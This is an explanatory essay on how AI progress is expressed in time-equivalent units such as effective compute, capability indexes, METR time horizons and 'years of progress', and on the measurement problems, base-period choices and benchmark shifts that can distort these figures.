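# What Time-Equivalent Units of AI Progress Hide and Distort

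## What the units are and how they are built

A score on an AI test means little to anyone who does not know the test, and models often max out a test within a few years of its release. So researchers, companies and forecasters express progress in more familiar terms, as the extra computing power an improvement was worth or the number of years it would have taken at some earlier pace. Phrases such as "effective compute" and "two years of progress in one year" come from these conversions.

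A prominent recent example comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). They estimated that the models' scores on an index of tests had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The news site Bot Mutiny, in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), restated this as roughly two years of past progress in the last year.

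To understand that sentence, a reader needs to know which earlier period defines the "year", which tests make up the index, and how points on the index are converted into time. Even the period is easy to confuse. METR's period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, compared the pace with the previous twelve months in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The figure of 1.9 applies only to METR's period.

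### Units of computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Two developers can use the same training compute and end up with models of very different quality because one has better algorithms or data. Software progress is the improvement in those algorithms and data, and researchers measure it by how much less training compute a developer needs to reach the same capability.

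Suppose a new training method matches the old one on a third of the compute. To keep up, a developer who stayed with the old method would have to spend three times as much, so the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain:

E = A × C

Effective compute is A × C, where C is the training compute of a run and A is the compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. If a new method has A = 3, a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger figure estimates how much compute the reference method would have needed to train an equally good model, not how many operations were performed. Like a price in constant dollars, it has meaning only relative to a stated base, which here is the reference method, for which A equals 1.

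The example assumes that the gain is the same number in both directions, which need not be true. Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) distinguishes how much more compute old algorithms would need to match new ones from how much less new algorithms need to match old ones. Suppose an old method scores 50 with one unit of compute, while a new method scores 50 with a third of a unit and 60 with a full unit. If the old method would need five units to score 60, the gain is 3 looking backward and 5 looking forward. Compute-equivalent gain is defined as the forward number, but the backward one is far cheaper to measure because it doesn't require an enormous run with an outdated method.

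In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) set out to measure improvements in algorithms separately from improvements in hardware. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 results on the ImageNet image-recognition test started the deep-learning boom. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images. For each later network, they calculated the compute needed to reach that accuracy by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images in one pass through the data, and the number of passes required. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, one version of ShuffleNet 25 times less and, by 2019, EfficientNet 44 times less. That means efficiency doubled every 16 months.

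Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that their 44-fold gain depends heavily on details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule often raised the measured efficiency of the later networks two- to fourfold. The same method gave a 61-fold gain on machine translation in only three years.

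Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the two trends. The compute of the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and algorithms had become 25 times more efficient by 2018, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They defined this growth as how far the models of 2012 would have to be scaled up to match those of 2018, with more compute, parameters, data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The factor of 25, however, was measured backward, from how much less compute newer algorithms needed to reach 2012 accuracy on one image task. Hernandez and Brown called the estimate speculative and thought 25 was probably too low, mainly because their method doesn't count the algorithms that first make a capability possible.

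The result also depends on the target chosen. Ho reports that Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the ImageNet exercise in 2022 and found that the time in which the required compute halves can differ tenfold between accuracy thresholds. To average over thresholds, they fitted a statistical model based on scaling laws, which are smooth curves relating a model's performance to its training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied that approach to language models in 2024.

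### Scales of capability

"The same capability" has to mean something measurable. The simplest measure is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. A benchmark separates models well only in the middle of its range. Two models that both score 99%, or both score zero, may differ greatly in capability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins many benchmarks into one longer scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. By June 2026 Epoch AI was combining 41 benchmarks. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. The formula is:

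predicted score = σ(α(C − D))

In this formula, C is the model's capability, given by its ECI (not compute, as above), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α sets how sharply the benchmark's scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of identical difficulty, 145.4. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21. Moving from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

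Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without release dates or compute figures. The scores do not determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI sets them by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rate of, say, 15 points a year therefore means nothing by itself, and Epoch AI advises that only a change in the rate is informative. Rescaling the index multiplies every rate by the same factor, which cancels when one rate is divided by another. Years of progress are also a ratio of this kind, so the index is an appealing way to measure them, provided that a point low on the scale really equals a point high on it. Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, uses a larger set of benchmarks and its own scale, so its points cannot be compared directly with Epoch's.

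To measure an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

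Time horizons are expressed in minutes, but they measure task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent works for two hours; agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also does not mean the agent has an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

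METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November, adding tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

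### Turning progress into years

Whatever the scale, the conversion to time is a division:

years of progress = amount of progress ÷ base rate

The base rate is the pace of progress in a chosen earlier period. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) applied the formula to METR's chart of Anthropic's models. The models in each of two pairs differed by 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points, and the trend line rose 29 points a year, so each gap equaled about three weeks of progress. If the line were half as steep, the same gap would equal about six weeks.

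In an invented example, a laboratory releases one model a year and tests each on a coding scale and a knowledge scale. Its index is the plain average of the two scores. The laboratory also measures each model's time horizon.

| Year | Coding | Knowledge | Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 minutes |
| 1 | 106 | 110 | 108 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 116 | 118 | 117 | 2 hours |
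| 3 | 130 | 126 | 128 | 4 hours |
| 4 | 154 | 134 | 144 | 16 hours |

How many years of progress did the laboratory make in year 4?

| Measure | Base period | Gain in year 4 | Base rate per year | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Years 1 to 3 | 16 points | 9.3 points | 1.7 |
| Index | Year 1 only | 16 points | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Index | Year 3 only | 16 points | 11 points | 1.5 |
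| Coding | Years 1 to 3 | 24 points | 10 points | 2.4 |
| Knowledge | Years 1 to 3 | 8 points | 8.7 points | 0.9 |
| Time horizon, in doublings | Years 1 to 3 | 2 doublings | 1 doubling | 2.0 |
| Time horizon, in hours | Years 1 to 3 | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 10.3 |

The first three rows differ only in the base period. Progress was already speeding up before year 4, so an early base makes the latest year look larger, and a late base makes it look smaller. The same happens with real data. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. A year at the 2025 pace therefore equals about 1.6 years at the long-run pace, or 1.4 years at the 2024 pace.

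The coding and knowledge rows show the effect of the benchmark basket, meaning the tests and their weights. The laboratory more than doubled its pace when measured on coding alone, but slowed slightly when measured on knowledge alone. Neither result is an error, and the index falls between them only because someone chose equal weights. A 2026 Epoch AI study found an acceleration on three of its four metrics but not on the fourth, which came from a single coding benchmark, WeirdML V2.

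The gap between 2.0 and 10.3 comes entirely from the conversion method. Both rows use the same horizons and base period, but one counts doublings and the other counts hours. Researchers nearly always count doublings, because the horizon has grown roughly exponentially and a count in hours would make almost any recent year look like a decade. But counting doublings assumes that every doubling is an equal step. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

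Converting growth in effective compute (E) into years also requires logarithms, and the result depends on whether "progress" means software progress or overall progress. Suppose that in a normal year the laboratory quadruples its training compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so E grows 12-fold. In year 4, compute again quadruples but the algorithms become nine times as efficient. That is two years of software progress, because nine is three times three. But E has grown 36-fold, which is only log 36 ÷ log 12, or about 1.4, years of overall progress.

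"Years" entered the debate mostly through worries about automated research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot forecasting study, starts from economic models in which AI that does AI research produces many years of progress, at the current rate, in months. Companies have since written the unit into policy. According to Cotra's summary, one part of a threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Whether a company has crossed such a line can depend on the base period. On the index in the invented series, progress in year 4 is at least twice as fast as in year 1 but well under twice as fast as in year 3, the fastest of the earlier years.

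## Whether a capability score can support a rate of progress

Converting score gains into years of progress makes sense only if each point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a jump from 100 to 110 on the ECI should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, Gregory Lewis argues instead that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. If he is right, charts of AI capability cannot show that progress is accelerating or "hitting the wall", though they can still show which models are better.

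### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, gave the usual classification of scales, which sorts them by how much a person can change the numbers without losing anything the measurement established.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which one scratches which, with topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. The gap in hardness between corundum and diamond is much larger than the gap between topaz and corundum, but the scale doesn't show this. Numbering the three minerals 8, 9 and 50 would fit the scratch tests just as well.

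An interval scale also has steps of equal size. If a pan of water warms from 10°C to 20°C in one hour and from 20°C to 40°C in the next, it warms twice as much in the second hour. The same is true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 104 and the rises are 18 and 36 degrees. But 40°C is not twice as hot as 20°C, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit have a ratio of about 1.5. Ratios between readings need a ratio scale, which also has a true zero, as length, duration and temperature in kelvin do.

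"Twice as capable" therefore needs a ratio scale. "Progress was twice as fast" compares two differences, so an interval scale is enough. On an ordinal scale, the claim is meaningless. For example, suppose a reference trend scores 100, 110 and 120 in years 0, 1 and 2, and a new model scores 140 in year 3. The last column replaces each score s with 2^((s − 100)/10), which keeps the models in the same order.

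| Year | Score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 110 | 2 |
| 2 | 120 | 4 |
| 3 | 140 | 16 |

On the original scale, the trend rose 10 points a year and the new model added 20 in year 3, which equals two years of progress. On the rescaled version, the trend rose 2 points in its last year and the new model added 12, which equals six years of progress.

This rescaling has a real counterpart. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that when the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a horizon in hours relates to the ECI much as the last column relates to the middle one. Ho and colleagues, who built the index, found that a straight-line relation between capability and the logarithm of the horizon explained 85% of the variation across models. On their original scale, where GPT-5 scored about 2.6, one unit of capability corresponds to a horizon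 40 times as long.

The rescaled trend of 1, 2, 4 is a curve, and extending the curve instead of its last slope gives two years again. Using a scale on which the base trend is straight therefore helps, but it isn't enough to determine the rate of progress. For any positive number r, the scores 100, 110, 120 and 140 can be mapped to 0, 1, 2 and 2 + r. The order stays the same, the base trend rises by exactly one point a year, and year 3 holds r years of progress. Progress in year 3 is half as fast as before if r = 0.5, and ten times as fast if r = 10. To rule out any of these values, an analyst has to know how the step from 120 to 140 compares with the steps below it, and the base trend contains no information about that.

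### Where the index gets its equal steps

In the ECI, the spacing between capability scores comes from the assumption that benchmark scores follow the logistic curve, which statisticians call the link function. Lewis gives the example of a benchmark with a slope of 1, where models that score 27%, 50% and 88% lie one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, level with it, and two units above it. The curve's shape makes the move from 27% to 50% count as one unit and the move from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis compares this with IQ tests, whose designers convert people's ranks into a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by stipulation.

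Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped straight line, on which the score rises in proportion to capability until it hits 0% or 100%. It fit about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4%, and the two did similarly well at predicting scores held out of the fit. But they imply different step sizes between models. If a developer's yearly models score 50%, 70% and 90% on one benchmark, the straight line gives two equal steps, which is steady progress, while the logistic curve makes the second step 1.6 times the first, which is a 60% acceleration.

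Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the plain ranking of the models, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of scores, and he expects the broad picture to survive any reasonable curve. This is weaker support for a rate of progress, because the ratio of two slopes can change a great deal while the correlation stays high. For example, the numbers between 0 and 1 also correlate at 0.97 with their own squares, yet squaring a steady climb from 0 to 1 makes it three times as fast in its second half as in its first.

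He gives more weight to another assumption, that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape and differs only in its position and steepness. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a version of the index that also reports a range of plausible scores for each model, but this version still makes the same assumption. The assumption matters because few models have been tested on both the old benchmarks and the new ones, and those few determine how the index aligns the two sets.

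Suppose two models score 80% and 90% on an old benchmark and 10% and 20% on a newer, harder one. A year later, a stronger model scores 60% on the new benchmark. If both benchmarks follow the logistic curve, the stronger model leads the better of the earlier two by 2.2 times the gap between them. If scores on the new benchmark rise in a straight line instead, the lead is 4 times that gap. With so little overlap, we can't tell from the data which case is true. Lewis points out that once an analyst lets each benchmark have its own shape, the scores determine capability only up to an order-preserving rescaling, so the scale is ordinal again.

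The steps in a capability score may not match what people mean by progress. In a version of Ho and colleagues' fit that reached back before 2023, GPT-4 scored 0.6 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 scored 1.0 units above GPT-4, but many users had felt that the earlier jump was bigger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the early estimates rest on sparse data, and that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller. Lewis offers a simpler explanation, that the intervals are products of the model's assumptions, so nobody should have expected them to match people's impressions.

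In chess, leaving draws aside, a 100-point rating lead gives the stronger player about a 64% chance of winning, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. Benchmarks could yield a scale with similarly consistent intervals if they all had the same slope. Even then, Lewis argues, the scale would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and how those odds relate to being good at mathematics or programming is a separate question. This problem hardly arises in chess, because being good at chess and winning games are nearly the same thing.

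### Benchmarks that change with the models

People write new benchmarks because the old ones no longer distinguish between current models. The measure therefore changes in response to what it measures, which Lewis considers the larger problem.

To show how such a scale can mislead, he considers using a model's rank as its score. Suppose Anthropic holds a very strong unreleased model, which he calls Claude Cthulhu, while every other developer has given up. If Anthropic releases it on 1 January 2027 with nothing in between, the top rank goes up by one, and progress seems to have slowed. If Anthropic releases a hundred small upgrades on the way to the same model, the top rank goes up by a hundred, even though the technology is identical.

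The supply of benchmarks can affect the ECI's trend in a similar way, although the ECI isn't a ranking and extra releases don't mechanically raise it. Progress might be slowing while each new benchmark separates models over a narrower range of ability, and the two trends together could produce a straight line. The fitting procedure estimates the slope of every benchmark, so it can in principle distinguish this from steady progress, but only by assuming that all the benchmarks' curves have the same shape.

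Lewis applies the argument to 2024, when the ECI's upward trend became steeper. That year, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and many new benchmarks appeared in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the index shifted toward the skills in which the new models excelled, part of the acceleration would reflect the change in the tests. He found that benchmarks from 2024 onward had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep when he removed a penalty in the fitting procedure that shrinks slopes. WeirdML, the benchmark on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, has a shallow slope.

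He calls this evidence far from conclusive, which seems right. The same pattern would appear if newer benchmarks really separate models more sharply and the index accounts for this correctly. It could also appear because most of the tested models are recent. Old benchmarks are too easy for them, and a benchmark on which every model scores near the maximum tends to get a shallow slope. Lewis did not refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks alone.

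To check the robustness of their estimate, Ho and colleagues refitted the trend a hundred times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The estimated rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits, compared with 0.55 for the full set. They also compared benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with ones the companies leave out, to see whether companies had tuned their models to the former. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results make it unlikely that a handful of tests drives the trend. They have little bearing on Lewis's point, because a random selection from a skewed set of benchmarks is usually skewed in the same way.

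Economists have dealt with a version of this problem for more than a century when measuring inflation. A base-weighted (Laspeyres) index tracks the cost of the goods people bought in the first year, and a current-weighted (Paasche) index tracks the cost of the goods they buy now. Suppose computers fall to a tenth of their old price while food doubles, and households spend half their money on each in both years. The base-weighted index rises 5%, while the current-weighted index falls 81% because the current basket holds ten times as many computers. Both calculations are correct, but the choice of basket determines whether prices appear to have risen or fallen.

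Economists can average the two indexes, or update the basket every year and link the results. They also have a theory that defines what they're trying to measure as the cost of keeping a household equally well off. Under standard assumptions, the true figure for a household with stable tastes lies between the two indexes. AI researchers have no comparable theory that places "true" capability between an index built on old benchmarks and one built on new ones, but they can at least show how far apart the two are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described plans to let users choose a subset of benchmarks and see the results under various "rebasings".

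### Whether the time horizon is independent evidence

METR's time horizon also began to rise faster in 2024. Lewis doubts that this independently confirms the trend in the ECI, even though METR uses its own tasks.

His first reason is that the two measures have nearly the same mathematical form. METR also fits a logistic curve, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human completion time in place of difficulty. Because METR gives each model all the tasks, the logarithm of the horizon closely follows the raw share of tasks solved. Each additional six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

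The tasks also come from different collections. Roughly the easiest quarter are short, single-step software actions, and most of the rest are longer software tasks from a set called HCAST. Lewis observes that scores start climbing faster at about 25%, where models have finished the short tasks and move on to the long ones. This could plausibly happen because small gains compound over many steps. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% adds five points on a one-step task, but it raises success on a task with ten steps in a row from 35% to 60%. Models that improved at a constant rate would then appear to speed up when they reached the longer tasks. Lewis suggests that the ECI and the time horizon share this distortion, because both moved from simple tests to multi-step ones just as developers introduced reasoning models.

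An odd result supports him. If someone edits METR's data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its 50% horizon drops by about a quarter. Those failures had flattened the fitted curve, and without them it is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A model can therefore score worse by making fewer mistakes, which shows that the measure fits one curve to two kinds of task.

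The time horizon has an advantage over the ECI here because the difficulty of its tasks comes from timing people, not from the models' own scores. Minutes also have a true zero and equal steps, but measuring progress in minutes inflates recent gains. The upgrade from Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719, would exceed all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis's reason for counting doublings instead is that the time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. The horizon also depends on whom METR timed. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its recruits on tasks from METR's codebase. Lewis thinks the choice of people shifts every horizon by a similar factor and leaves the shape of the trend mostly unchanged.

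### Replies to Lewis

Few commenters on Lewis's *General capability* defended the scales. One wrote that "basically everyone who works on the metrics you're talking about agrees with you". Another argued that the ECI and the time horizon express the same quantity in different units, so steady growth in one is exponential growth in the other. Lewis had made much the same point, but it does not settle which unit, if either, a "year of progress" should use.

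The most useful reply concerned temperature, which Lewis's essay treats as the model of a good scale. The commenter pointed out that two kinds of thermometer set to agree at 0°C and 100°C can disagree everywhere else, and that even the kelvin scale isn't the natural one for every purpose. Engineers handle this by choosing measurements that predict an outcome they need and repeatedly checking whether the prediction still holds. By that standard, we could put some trust in the ECI's steps if they predicted something outside the benchmarks. The ECI's close relation to the time horizon is a start, but a shared distortion would also produce that relation.

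Lewis doesn't claim that every rescaling is equally reasonable. People can often tell that one gap is larger than another. Nearly everyone would agree, for example, that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Similarly, capability is surely closer to proportional to the ECI than to the ECI raised to the 250th power. This rules out the most extreme rescalings in the table above, but not mildly nonlinear ones, which are enough to turn a doubled pace into one that is 1.5 or 3 times as fast.

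He ends up preferring economic indicators because money has clear units and people care about it directly. A commenter agreed that revenue was a nice number, but added that Anthropic's revenue would match that of the rest of the world economy in about three years if its current trend continued. Clear units make a trend well defined, but extending it can still give an implausible answer.

### Matching dates instead of points

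The best argument for stating progress in time is that a time lag doesn't depend on whether the steps of a score are equal. Suppose that, in the table's example, a second developer releases a model in year 3 that scores 110. The reference trend first reached 110 in year 1, so this model is two years behind. On the rescaled version, the model scores 2, which the trend also first reached in year 1. The lag is the same on every order-preserving rescaling, because when a model first reached a given score depends only on the order of the scores.

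Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 ECI points, or four months. The gap in points depends on the logistic curve, but measuring it in months only requires knowing which closed models were at least as good and when they came out.

Compute-equivalent gains have the same advantage. To find how much compute an old method needs to match a new one, a researcher only has to recognize when the two are equally good. Lewis accepts that this puts algorithmic efficiency on a ratio scale, but adds that a model with ten times the effective compute is not necessarily ten times as capable.

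Date-matching can turn a small error in a score into a large error in the date if the leading models were improving slowly at the time. Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. If it had scored 150, well within Epoch AI's margin of error, it would only have matched GPT-5 from August 2025, and the lag would have been at least eight months. The dates still depend on the choice of benchmarks and the curve used in the fit, because changing either can change which of two models scores higher.

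The greater limit is that date-matching works only for scores some earlier model has already reached. In the table, the reference trend stops at 120 and the new model scores 140, so someone has to extend the trend to say when it would have reached 140. On the original scale, it would get there in year 4, two years after it reached 120. On the rescaled version, at 2 points a year, it would get there in year 8, six years after it reached 120. These are the same two answers as before, so extending the trend brings back the disagreement over step sizes. A leading developer's newest model always has this problem, because it is better than every model on the reference trend. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast is a ratio of two slopes, so it depends on the equal steps that date-matching avoids. Waiting a few years for the old trend to catch up wouldn't help,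 since no developer stays on it.

Education researchers face this problem when they convert the effects of teaching programs into "years of learning". They divide a gain in test scores by the gain pupils usually make in a year, and the usual gain shrinks as children get older. *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* (Hill, Bloom and colleagues, 2008) puts American pupils' yearly gain in reading at 1.52 standard deviations between kindergarten and first grade and 0.06 between eleventh and twelfth. A program that raises reading scores by 0.2 standard deviations therefore equals about an eighth of a year of learning for a first-grader and more than three years for a twelfth-grader.

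Baird and Pane (2019), in *Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics*, compared years of learning with three other ways of explaining a program's effect to the public: comparing it with the effects of other programs, giving the change in a pupil's chance of passing a proficiency threshold, and giving the number of percentiles an average pupil would move up. They concluded that years of learning performed worst and percentiles best. Percentiles are appealing partly because they depend only on the order of the pupils, but they need a stable population to rank against. AI has no such population, because the set of models grows whenever a company releases one. A model's percentile would therefore depend on the release schedule, as its rank does in Lewis's example.

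## Software progress estimated from published models

Running outdated methods at the scale of today's leading models would cost too much, so most estimates of software progress use models that developers have already released. Researchers take each model's release date, capability score and estimated training compute, and calculate how fast the compute needed for a given score has been falling. That yearly rate is the base rate for any claim that a software gain was worth a certain number of years.

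### Lines on a graph

In a 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the simpler method "lines on a graph". The researcher chooses a capability level and, from the models that reached it, keeps the first and each later one that used less training compute than any before it. They then plot these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against time and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the rate of software progress. If the lowest training compute falls from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, software progress is 10× a year.

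In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this on models from 2019 to 2023. The compute needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, halved every 5.9 months, falling about 4× a year. For Nvidia's Megatron-LM, released the same year, it halved every 14.9 months, falling 1.7× a year. Because the rate depended so much on the reference model, they relied on a statistical model instead.

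Aaron Scher found much higher rates for later models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point of the index, Scher fitted a line to the compute needed to reach that score. That compute fell 16× a year on the median line and about 60× a year on an average of the lines that Scher weighted by judgment. After considering other evidence, Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

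The individual lines varied far more than these averages suggest. The compute needed to reach an index score of 45 fell about 30,000× a year, while the compute needed to reach 50 fell about 2×. Ho and colleagues found similar variation in their 2025 paper on the method behind the ECI. They used capability bands 0.3 units wide, on a scale where GPT-5 scores about 2.6, and got rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300× and the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10×, although the two share two-thirds of their range. Ho and colleagues considered this way of estimating progress unreliable and used it only as a check.

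### Statistical models

The other method fits one equation linking capability, compute and date to all the models at once. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which Scher calls the canonical estimate, starts from a scaling law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better software has the same effect as multiplying N and D by factors that each grow by a fixed percentage every year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so multiplying the two yearly growth factors gives a single yearly rate for compute.

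They fitted the equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, another standard collection of text. The compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved every 8.4 months, falling 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×. The published version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 64× to 1.5× a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, not the later training that turns a model into an assistant or teaches it to reason.

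The much-quoted figure that software improved 22,000× between 2014 and 2023 comes from the same paper. It extrapolates the yearly rate over nine years. Ho and colleagues note that they observed no gain as large as 10,000× in their data, and they warn that some innovations help only at certain scales of compute.

They also tested whether progress had sped up, by letting the rate change at a cutoff year between 2016 and 2020. The estimated rate was higher after every cutoff, but the increase was more than slight only for 2017, and they concluded that they had too little data to detect a modest acceleration. The most widely used base rate is therefore an average over eleven years, and the method behind it can't show whether the pace changed during that time.

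Later studies use a shorter equation:

C = k × ln F + b

C is the model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the software. Software progress is the part of the rise in capability that extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate total factor productivity, as the growth in output that increases in capital and labor don't explain. Software progress is estimated as a remainder, so any error in the estimated effect of compute carries over into it.

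To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe. They had enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models. k was 0.18 for the first generation, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Using the average of 0.168, they estimated that software quality at the frontier rose 0.297 units a year, which equals a compute saving of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. Across the three generations, the plausible rates ranged from 1× to 50×.

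A small change in k has a large effect because k enters the calculation twice. The best models in that study had been improving by 0.55 units a year, and I assume that training compute grows 5× a year, the current figure in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If k is 0.20, compute explains 0.32 units of the yearly improvement and software explains the other 0.23, which is equivalent to a 3.1× increase in compute. If k is 0.12, compute explains only 0.19 units and software explains 0.36. Each unit also corresponds to a larger increase in compute when k is lower, so the software gain is equivalent to an increase of about 20×.

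Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the same logic to METR's time horizon. They found that within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family and Meta's Llama 3.1 family, ten times the training compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3× a year, which with fixed software would require training compute to grow roughly 14× a year. Training compute grew about 4× a year, which leaves about 3.5× for software, with a 95% interval from 2× to 37×. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this one includes some of the gains from post-training. Whitfill and colleagues advise caution because they estimated the effect of compute from only two model families.

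| Study | Models and method | Software progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only; scaling law with a yearly bonus | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90% interval) |
| MIRI (Scher), 2025 | Models from 2023–2025; lines on a graph | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted average) | 2× to 200× (80% interval around Scher's overall guess of 20×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models since 2023; k from three Llama generations | 6× | 1× to 50× (across generations) |
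| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Same collection; regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Same collection; lines on a graph | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× (across bands) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR time horizons; k from two families | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95% interval) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgment based on the studies above, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

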